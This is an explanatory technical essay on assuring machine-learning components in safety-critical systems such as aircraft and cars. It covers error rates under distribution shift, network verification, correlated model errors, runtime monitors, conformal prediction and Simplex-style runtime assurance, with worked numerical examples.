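By the rule of three, if the system detected 15,000 different signs without a failure, that would show with 95 percent confidence that it meets its target. A manufacturer could run that test, but not the one needed to show that a system meets the 10⁻⁹ target for catastrophic failures. Failure-mode analysis can therefore include a learned model, using its measured failure rate, when the consequences of failure are minor, at least while the conditions stay the same.

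### An error rate belongs to a place as well as a network

Pai defines the failure probability of a fixed network as

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × e(x), over all inputs x,

where P(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and e(x) is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so the only randomness is in which images arrive. Someone can change the failure rate without touching the network, just by flying the aircraft somewhere else.

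Suppose the runway network has these error rates, and the manufacturer tests it at a sunny airport before an operator takes it to a foggy one:

| Conditions | Error rate | Share of approaches, sunny airport | Share of approaches, foggy airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.01% | 90% | 50% |
| Rain or dusk | 0.1% | 9% | 30% |
| Fog or snow | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | | 0.07% | 1.0% |

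The error rate is 15 times higher at the second airport, although the network is just as accurate there in each kind of weather. This is one form of distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on very different patients. They also list gaps in the training data and differences between simulated and real images.

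A vane's failure rate depends on conditions too, since ice can jam it. But engineers know which conditions matter, such as temperature, moisture and vibration, and can test the vane at the extremes. A network's error rate may depend on something they wouldn't think to test, such as the colour of the grass. The difference is one of degree, because ordinary software can also fail under conditions nobody tested, as it did on Ariane 5.

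One remedy is to measure the error rate separately in each condition. In the example, the overall rate cannot exceed 5 percent, whatever the mix of weather, because that is the rate in the worst conditions. The National Academies similarly recommend setting a required accuracy for each scenario in the operational domain. This protects against a change in the mix of known scenarios, but not against a scenario missing from the list.

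Another remedy is to update the rate during use. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulated a convoy of vehicles that use a neural network to read speed-limit signs. A statistical check compares the camera images with the training data, and its result goes into a larger probability model along with the vehicles' speeds, the gaps between them and sensor quality. If the images differ too much from the training data, the vehicles fall back to simpler cruise control. The analysis then uses a current estimate instead of a fixed rate, but that estimate can be no more reliable than the check.

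### Proofs for small networks

A mathematical proof could avoid these statistical problems, because it holds however often each input occurs. The best-known early case involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers compressed its table of about two gigabytes, which listed the best manoeuvre for each situation, into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

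In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. They used it to prove, for example, that the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They also found a counterexample to at least one other rule they had expected to hold.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we fix which units pass their number on and which output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the Reluplex work also proved this verification problem NP-complete.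 Verifiers that always give a definite answer can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case.

Modern verifiers save time by calculating bounds. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. It calculates a + b and a − b, then adds the results. The simplest method bounds each result between −2 and 2, and therefore bounds their sum between −4 and 4. But b cancels out, so the sum is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. If the safety limit is 3, the simplest method cannot prove that the network is safe, even though it is safe. A better method tracks how the results depend on a and b. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

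Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the problems set that year, which include these:

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Example of what the verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys a rule over a range of situations |
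| Estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate changes little when sensor readings do |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same after tiny colour changes |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

These are test problems, and the tools do not solve all of them. The vision transformers are deliberately small and classify only about 60 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as "an open problem".

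Verification can fail for reasons other than a model's size. *Veriphi* (2026) applied a verifier to a 105.8-million-parameter model that plans cargo for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. For four of ten sample problems, the verifier proved that the model's answer would hold under 5 percent changes to the problem, taking an average of 2.6 seconds on each. It gave no such guarantee for the other six.

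For image networks, verifiers mostly prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives one picture the same label under small changes. If the picture has 3,072 colour values and each can go up or down by one step out of 255, a single proof covers more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ pictures. That is far too many to test, but they all look the same to a person. The proof does not cover a picture of a different runway or show that the original label was right.

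ACAS Xu was easier because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers could write rules about them. The National Academies note that nobody knows how to specify mathematically that an image contains a car. One of the competition's problems involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. To avoid the difficulty of specifying what an image contains, researchers attached a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers for the surroundings. A verifier can then cover a whole range of positions, but only for images the second network can generate.

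Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because a counterexample very close to a limit could be valid in one calculation and invalid in another. An aircraft manufacturer would need a proof that allows for the rounding in its own computer.

### Smooth on average, sudden in each case

Suppose fog gradually thickens over 1,000 different runways, and the network's output for each runway goes from right to wrong in a single step, at a different fog density for each. Its accuracy across all the runways might fall from 99 percent to 95 and then to 80, which looks like graceful degradation. But an aircraft lands on one runway at a time, so its crew faces a sudden failure. The network's confidence score often drops as the image gets worse, but not reliably.

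A simple classifier shows how a wrong answer can come with high confidence. It takes a small colour picture, stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies each number by either 0.1 or −0.1, and adds the results and a constant to get a score s. Its confidence that the picture shows a runway is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 5 means 99.3 percent. If a picture of a runway scores 5, changing every number by 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range, in the direction that lowers the score brings it down to about −4.6. The classifier is then about 99 percent confident that the picture does not show a runway.

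| How the numbers change | Typical change in score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down at random | 0.17 either way | "Runway", still about 99% confident |
| Each in the direction that lowers the score | −9.6 | "No runway", 99% confident |

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they work because small changes to a linear classifier's input add up when they are chosen to push its output in one direction, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are more complicated than a linear classifier, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for such attacks to work.

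RobustBench tests networks against attacks of this kind. In its best-known setting, attackers may change each colour value in a small picture by up to 8 steps out of 255, and an answer counts only if it stays right under attack. The National Academies report that even after years of work, the best networks had not got much above 70 percent. That figure dates from the end of 2024 and describes a deliberate attack, so it does not predict errors in ordinary fog. Researchers have also fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers. An enemy may well try such an attack on a military system, and a failure rate then means little because the enemy chooses the input.

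Networks can also fail suddenly without an attacker. The National Academies describe racing drones that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After someone changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed the drones.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The usual protection against one wrong output is to compare several. However, models trained on similar data can make the same errors because they learn from the same gaps, labelling mistakes and misleading backgrounds. Some inputs are also hard for any model. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in programs that students had written separately.

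Most of the large measurements of shared errors come from language models answering exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to catch by comparing one model's answers with another's.

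A majority vote can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5 percent of questions correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Weaker models probably explain part of the shortfall, but the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

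Estimating common-cause failures from pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2 percent). A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3 percent, or about eight problems. The observed count is small, and a few of the 17 problems may have had a wrong answer key.

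Different models' errors overlap only partly, and the amount of overlap varies with the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 practical calculations and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between models in which problems they got right or wrong. It concludes that combining different models could be more robust than using any one of them.

There is less evidence for vision networks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports preliminary results suggesting that engineers cannot assume that networks make independent errors, even when the networks use different sources of data. Those results do not directly apply to sensors as different as a camera and a radar. For the runway network, a radar is a better second source than another camera network, because fog that hides the runway from one camera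 also hides it from the other.

### Language models and agents

Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also produce different results from the same request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and found that agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts success, improved only slightly across these releases, while accuracy rose much more. Most agents coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, but they had more trouble when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

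An average success rate hides these differences. An agent with 90 percent success might always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, so users could learn to do those themselves. Another might fail one time in ten on every task, and would have only a 59 percent chance of completing a given task five times in a row. Neither pattern shows how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score, since an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time could still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent. They found fewer violations of the airline's rules in the newest models, and severe ones were rare. But five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 runs. Even if all 130 were independent and none contained a severe failure, the true rate of severe failures could still be as high as 2.3 percent.

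## Detecting when a learned model is wrong

A system can tolerate a learned model's errors if something catches the dangerous ones in time. A simple formula gives the share it has to catch:

undetected error rate = error rate × (1 − detection coverage)

Suppose the runway network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, and every undetected error is catastrophic. To keep catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per hour, we need checks that miss at most one error in 100,000, a coverage of 99.999 percent. The requirement is looser if an undetected error would do less harm. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three.

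| Effect of an undetected error | Ceiling per hour | Coverage needed | Errors to catch without a miss, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 99.9% | 3,000 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 99.999% | 300,000 |

The network would take 3 billion hours to make 300,000 dangerous errors. A direct test of the 10⁻⁹ target would take just as long, so adding a monitor does not by itself shorten the testing. Engineers can provoke errors faster with simulated fog or faulty sensors, but the monitor's measured coverage then applies only if the artificial errors resemble real ones.

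Satellite receivers can meet strict limits on undetected errors because they take more distance measurements than they need, and all of them have to fit one position. A single camera image offers no such cross-check, so engineers have to look for other signs of error.

### The model's own confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, and the simplest check rejects answers that score below a threshold. The scores are accurate only if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, according to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026).

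The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a network gives 800 answers with 99 percent confidence and gets 97 percent of them right, and gives 200 with 80 percent confidence and gets 60 percent of them right. Its expected calibration error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percentage points.

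*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the most widely used way to calibrate a trained network. The method divides the network's scores by a constant T before converting them to confidences. Engineers choose T to fit a set of examples with known answers. In the runway classifier described earlier, a score of 5 meant 99.3 percent confidence. With T = 2, the score becomes 2.5, which means 92 percent.

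Calibrating a classifier's confidence does not make its errors easier to find. If the classifier has only two possible answers, temperature scaling keeps the pictures in the same order of confidence, so a rejection threshold adjusted by the same scaling would reject the same pictures. A network that gives 99 percent confidence on every picture and is right on 99 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

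Calibration can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers when the data come from a new source. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) chose T using one collection of chest X-rays and applied it to another. T was below 1, which raises confidence in every answer, and average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings tested. The expected calibration error gave mixed results, so someone who checked only that measure could have missed the problem.

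### Unfamiliar inputs

Another check raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. It can use simple properties such as brightness. If 99 percent of training pictures had an average brightness between 0.3 and 0.8, a picture at 0.1 would trigger the alarm. Other versions compare the values a new picture produces inside the network with those that training pictures produced.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds runways. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational domain. The second checked the picture's brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network. The tests used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the network had not seen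 in training. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of them by a strict standard of accuracy.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Picture properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

Rejecting 41 percent of the pictures at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors, so the combination did only slightly better than chance. The network was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the pictures that the combination accepted. The monitor of values inside the network was the most selective, at about twice the chance level. The comparison is a little unfair to the position check, which is meant to reject pictures from outside the operational domain even when the network gets them right.

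The picture-properties monitor did much better on some deliberately degraded pictures. In the thickest simulated fog, it caught 96 percent of the errors, but only by rejecting 95 percent of all the pictures. With a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, it caught 16 percent. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

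### Gradual changes in the inputs

One slightly dark picture is normal, but a hundred in a row suggest that the light or the camera has changed. SafeML is a family of methods that measure how far recent inputs are from the training data. One of its measures is the Wasserstein distance. For two equally long lists of numbers, this is the average gap between matching entries once both lists are sorted. If three training pictures have brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three recent ones have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is 0.2.

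SafeML judges whether a distance is large by drawing many random samples from the training data and measuring their distances too. It raises an alarm if at most 1 in 100 of those distances is as large as the distance for the recent inputs.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues applied this test to the pixels of single road-sign pictures in a simulated vehicle convoy. When speeds and distances looked normal, the calculated probability that the convoy should fall back to simpler cruise control was 4 percent without an alarm and 54 percent with one. Their main results cover only ten cases, of which SafeML flagged eight, including two signs that the network had read correctly. They acknowledge occasional misses but give no rate, so the study has no coverage figure to compare with 99.999 percent.

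*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), points out that there is often no correct answer to check a model's output against while it is in use. Comparing inputs is a substitute, but it fails when the inputs look the same and their meaning changes, which engineers call concept drift. For example, a model might estimate a drone's remaining flight time from its battery voltage. As the battery ages, the same voltages keep appearing, but each one means less flight time.

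### Physics, other sensors and written rules

Some of a learned model's errors can be detected because they are physically impossible. If its estimate of the runway's position moves 30 metres sideways between two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart, the aircraft would have to be flying sideways at 300 metres per second, so at least one estimate must be wrong. This check does not depend on how similar the pictures are to the model's training data, but it can miss an error that stays constant or grows slowly. The estimate can also be compared with a map or radar.

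In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a monitor called FAME by turning a written rule into a small program. The rule requires a network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of video frames. They tested the monitor in a driving simulator with 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones, which included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians.

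The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without any sign of trouble. FAME caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5 percent, and raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs. In one case, glare from a low sun made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 frames, and FAME detected that the pedestrian it had been tracking had vanished.

In both failures that FAME missed, the network labelled a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian a statue. A simulator has a record of which objects are real pedestrians, but a car on the road would need another sensor or a separate detector to apply the rule.

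The 93.5 percent coverage estimate is based on only 31 failures, so the data are compatible with a true coverage of 79 to 99 percent. It also applies to violations of only one rule, in simulation. Even if 93.5 percent of all dangerous errors were detected, the runway network would make an undetected one about every 155,000 hours, a rate 6,500 times the ceiling for catastrophic failures.

### Conformal prediction

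Conformal prediction widens a model's answer until it contains the truth with a chosen probability. For the runway network, with a probability of 90 percent, it could work like this:

1. Engineers run the trained network on 99 new pictures and measure how far it misplaces the runway's left edge in each.
2. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. Suppose the 90th is 12 pixels.
3. In use, the network reports that the edge is within 12 pixels of its estimate.

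If the next picture comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This works for any network, though a less accurate one gets wider margins. Engineers would need at least 99,999 pictures for a probability of 99.999 percent.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new pictures were equally likely to arrive in any order. Pictures from a foggy airport are not exchangeable with pictures from a sunny one. The guarantee also holds only on average. If one picture in ten shows fog, coverage of 95 percent in clear weather and 45 percent in fog still averages 90 percent.

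Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction to the boxes that neural networks draw around runways. A landing system needs the whole runway inside the box to calculate the aircraft's position reliably, but few of the original boxes contained it. The researchers aimed for 70 percent of boxes to contain the whole runway and reached 74 to 77 percent by making the boxes 11 to 16 percent larger in each direction. This is a useful improvement, but a landing system would need a far higher target and therefore larger boxes.

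The guarantee can fail badly when conditions change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of putting a margin around a prediction on seven engineering problems. The target was for the margin to cover the true value 95 percent of the time. On data like the training data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6 percent coverage in every problem. On harder cases, such as days hotter than any in a power plant's records and a new type of jet engine fault, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always answer. The twelfth, a conformal method that adjusts for changed inputs, declined to answer 85 percent of the time. Declining is safer, but it leaves the system without a prediction.

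*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can fail when the only change is how common each diagnosis is, even if each kind of picture looks the same as before. Engineers can recalibrate with new examples from each place if they know that conditions have changed. *WATCH* (2025) uses the same ranking idea to look for such changes, since a new example with an extreme rank is evidence of a shift.

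### Coverage in a test and coverage in use

A monitor's coverage, the share of errors it catches, depends on the mix of errors, much as the runway network's error rate depended on the weather. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of errors from sudden glare but only 10 percent of steady, confident mislabelling. Its coverage would be about 90 percent in a test where glare causes nine in ten errors, but about 55 percent in service if glare causes only half of them.

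Engineers can measure a learned model's performance separately in each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, did this for a network that detects people in images of roads. Their method estimates how often the network is right in each combination of weather and time of day, but it does not detect individual errors.

| Situation | People in the pictures | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
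|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

CUBICS adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that tiny samples do not produce extreme estimates. The test data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. CUBICS estimates the detection rate there at 33 percent instead of zero, with high uncertainty. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, the overall detection rate for people was still 65.3 percent, but CUBICS gave it about 21 times the uncertainty of the simple pooled figure, which did not reflect how little was known about the rare situations.

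Engineers could use such a table to keep a vehicle out of fog until they have more data, and could make a similar table for a monitor's coverage. But as conditions are added, there is soon too little data for each situation. Ten conditions with three possible values each make 59,049 situations, not counting any that nobody defined. CUBICS also treats missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one just in front of the car.

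Several checks together can catch more errors than one. If three checks each miss 2 percent of errors independently, together they miss only 8 errors in a million, which would meet the 99.999 percent requirement. But if all three miss the same one error in 1,000, their combined coverage cannot exceed 99.9 percent. This is another case of common-cause failure, and a likely cause is a new object that the network classifies with high confidence as a familiar one.

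### Why some novelty looks familiar

The National Academies describe deep networks as "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. Airports mark a closed runway with a large X. If the training pictures show only open runways, the network does not need to represent the X, and a closed runway may produce almost the same internal values as an open one. A detector that uses only those values cannot reliably tell the two apart at any threshold.

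*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors that look for unusual internal values or low confidence cannot eliminate such errors, because neither is the same as the input being new. *CORE* (2026) identifies the same problem in detectors that use only a network's outputs. One way around it is to use outside knowledge. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares a person detector with a separate, broadly trained model to catch missed people when the detector's own signals look normal. The second model will also have gaps, but they may be different ones.

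Novelty detectors are also hard to test, as the National Academies point out. Once engineers have pictures of closed runways, they will usually want to train on them, and then closed runways are no longer novel. They can hold some pictures back for testing, but the result applies to future surprises only if those surprises resemble the ones engineers already know about.

There is also a mathematical limit to what detectors can learn from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if some training method gets ever closer to the best available detector as the number of examples grows, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up later. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), sets out when no training method can do this.

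One obstacle to learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is overlap, where the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. The best detector then depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive and how often, but the training examples are the same regardless, so they cannot be used to choose it. Even without overlap, detection can be impossible to learn if the range of possible cases is wide enough. It is learnable under narrower conditions, for instance when unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working" detection algorithm.

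Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful result by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of examples needed differ from case to case, which makes detection learnable in several settings where it was not before. Neither result rules out a good detector for one well-defined task. But a manufacturer needs to know that its training set is large enough, and the relaxed definition does not guarantee that any single number of examples is enough for every case.

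### The cost of false alarms

Engineers can raise coverage by making a monitor more sensitive, but it will also reject more correct answers. Suppose the runway network processes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the monitor wrongly rejects one correct answer in a million. In the 10,000 hours it takes the network to make one dangerous error, the monitor raises about 360 false alarms. Even if it catches the error, only one alarm in 361 is real. Pilots could learn to ignore the alarms, as some have with false terrain warnings.

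Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding would remove most isolated false alarms but delay the response, just as waiting for several missed heartbeats does on a radio link. It would help less with false alarms that come in runs, for example when an unusual but harmless runway surface looks unfamiliar in every picture.

FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent per run. If each run lasted one minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour. The researchers warn that sudden braking on a clear road can be dangerous.

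The same applies to any response that an alarm triggers. At 360 false alarms in 10,000 hours, the runway monitor would cause a needless fallback about once every 28 hours. For catastrophes from these fallbacks to stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour, fewer than one fallback in 36 million could be catastrophic.

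## Limiting what a learned component can do

A detector has to determine whether a learned model's output is right, which is often as hard as the model's own task. Runtime assurance avoids this by using a simple, verified monitor to check only whether a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the system safe if it took over. The learned model stays in control, even if it makes mistakes, until just before the backup would no longer be able to keep the system safe. The backup then takes over.

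Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design, called Simplex, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis Sha supervised, writes that it combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is simple enough to prove correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but can't add, delete or change any, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

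A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore accepts any command, even a poor one, that leaves the system in a state from which the simple controller can recover. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. The normal software should keep the airplane within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

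In such a design, engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs in time and works correctly.

### Finding the switching point

For a car, the loop could look like this:

```
every 0.1 seconds:
    state   = read_sensors()
    command = learned_controller(state)
    worst   = worst state possible before the brakes could act
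    if the car can still stop safely from worst:
        send(command)
    else:
        send(full_braking)
```

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and full braking slows it at 5 m/s². The sensor readings are 0.2 seconds old, the next check is 0.1 seconds away, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. If the monitor allows one more command, 0.5 seconds can pass between the reading and the start of braking. The learned controller could accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s² throughout that time, so the monitor's calculation has to use that worst case.

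| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Travel in 0.5 seconds while speeding up to 21 m/s | 10.25 m |
| Braking from 21 m/s to a stop, 21² ÷ (2 × 5) | 44.1 m |
| Allowance for error in the measured distance | 2 m |
| Switching point | 56.35 m |

The monitor applies the brakes when the measured distance falls below about 56 metres. A learned controller that starts braking gently at 105 metres and stops five metres short of the lorry never triggers the monitor.

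A short proof shows that braking in time is enough. Let h = d − v²/2a, where d is the distance to the lorry, v the speed and a the braking rate. During braking, d and v²/2a both shrink at v metres per second, so h stays constant. If h is positive when the brakes start to act, the car stops h metres from the lorry.

For more complex systems, engineers look for a function called a barrier certificate, which plays the same role as h. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use these functions to find the region from which the simple controller can always recover. At each step, their monitor checks whether the unverified controller could take the system out of that region before the next decision. They applied the method to a water-tank pump and to a car that has to obey stop signs.

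The proof holds only if the actual braking rate is at least as high as the one used in the monitor. The table below gives the switching point for a dry road and for a slippery one that halves the braking rate.

| Speed | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 19 m | 31 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 56 m | 100 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 113 m | 209 m |

If the monitor is set for a dry road and the road is slippery, a car doing 72 km/h could still hit the lorry at about 52 km/h. If it is always set for a slippery road, it will often brake unnecessarily. Worn brakes have the same effect as a slippery road, so a physical fault can make the monitor unreliable even if its software is perfect.

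### Protecting pilots, then replacing them

The unverified component can also be a person. Sha gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. The pump has to keep the dose safe no matter how often the patient presses the button.

The US Air Force has used this kind of design on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If waiting any longer would leave too little room to pull up, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

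The height an aircraft needs to pull out of a dive depends strongly on the dive angle. At 200 metres per second, an aircraft pulling up at 5 g follows a curve with a radius of about 1,020 metres. It loses about 140 metres of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 510 metres from a 60-degree dive. If it first takes a second to roll upright, the totals are about 240 and 680 metres.

The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them, so this one waits until the last moment to intervene. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. The system is less help when a new radio mast is missing from its map or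 when it has the wrong position for the aircraft.

Avoiding collisions with the ground is a favourable case for runtime assurance because the ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and one manoeuvre avoids it nearly every time.

In September 2023, machine-learning agents trained in simulation flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of it. Monitoring software disconnects the agent if the aircraft exceeds set limits and returns control to safety pilots on board, who can also disconnect the agent themselves. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme, reported in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to disconnect the agent during the dogfights.

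The team made more than 100,000 lines of software changes over 21 test flights. If safety had depended on the agents' record, the team would have had to start that record again after each change. Because the limits and the safety pilots stayed in place whatever the agents did, the team could change the agents and fly again. The flights are weak evidence of how an agent would perform without that protection. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13 percent per flight.

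### How much a simple channel adds

Designers also need to quantify how much the simple part reduces the risk. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, do this for a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails, while channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it would never fail however long it ran. They based this system on the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has a complex channel with about 100,000 lines of code and a simple channel that is hard-wired.

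If A fails on a demand with probability p_A, and B has probability p_B of being imperfect, then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof takes four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system then fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect.
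4. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. It therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities multiply.

If channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and channel B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two probabilities shows that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. This multiplication is not valid for the failure rates of two channels that both fail occasionally, such as Knight and Leveson's student programs, because a hard input makes both more likely to fail.

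"Perfect" here means free of dangerous failures rather than compliant with a written specification, which may be wrong. A single failure of B in final testing invalidates the claim. The bound also assumes that the channels share no sensor or other mechanism that could disable both, and that the assessor knows p_A and p_B.

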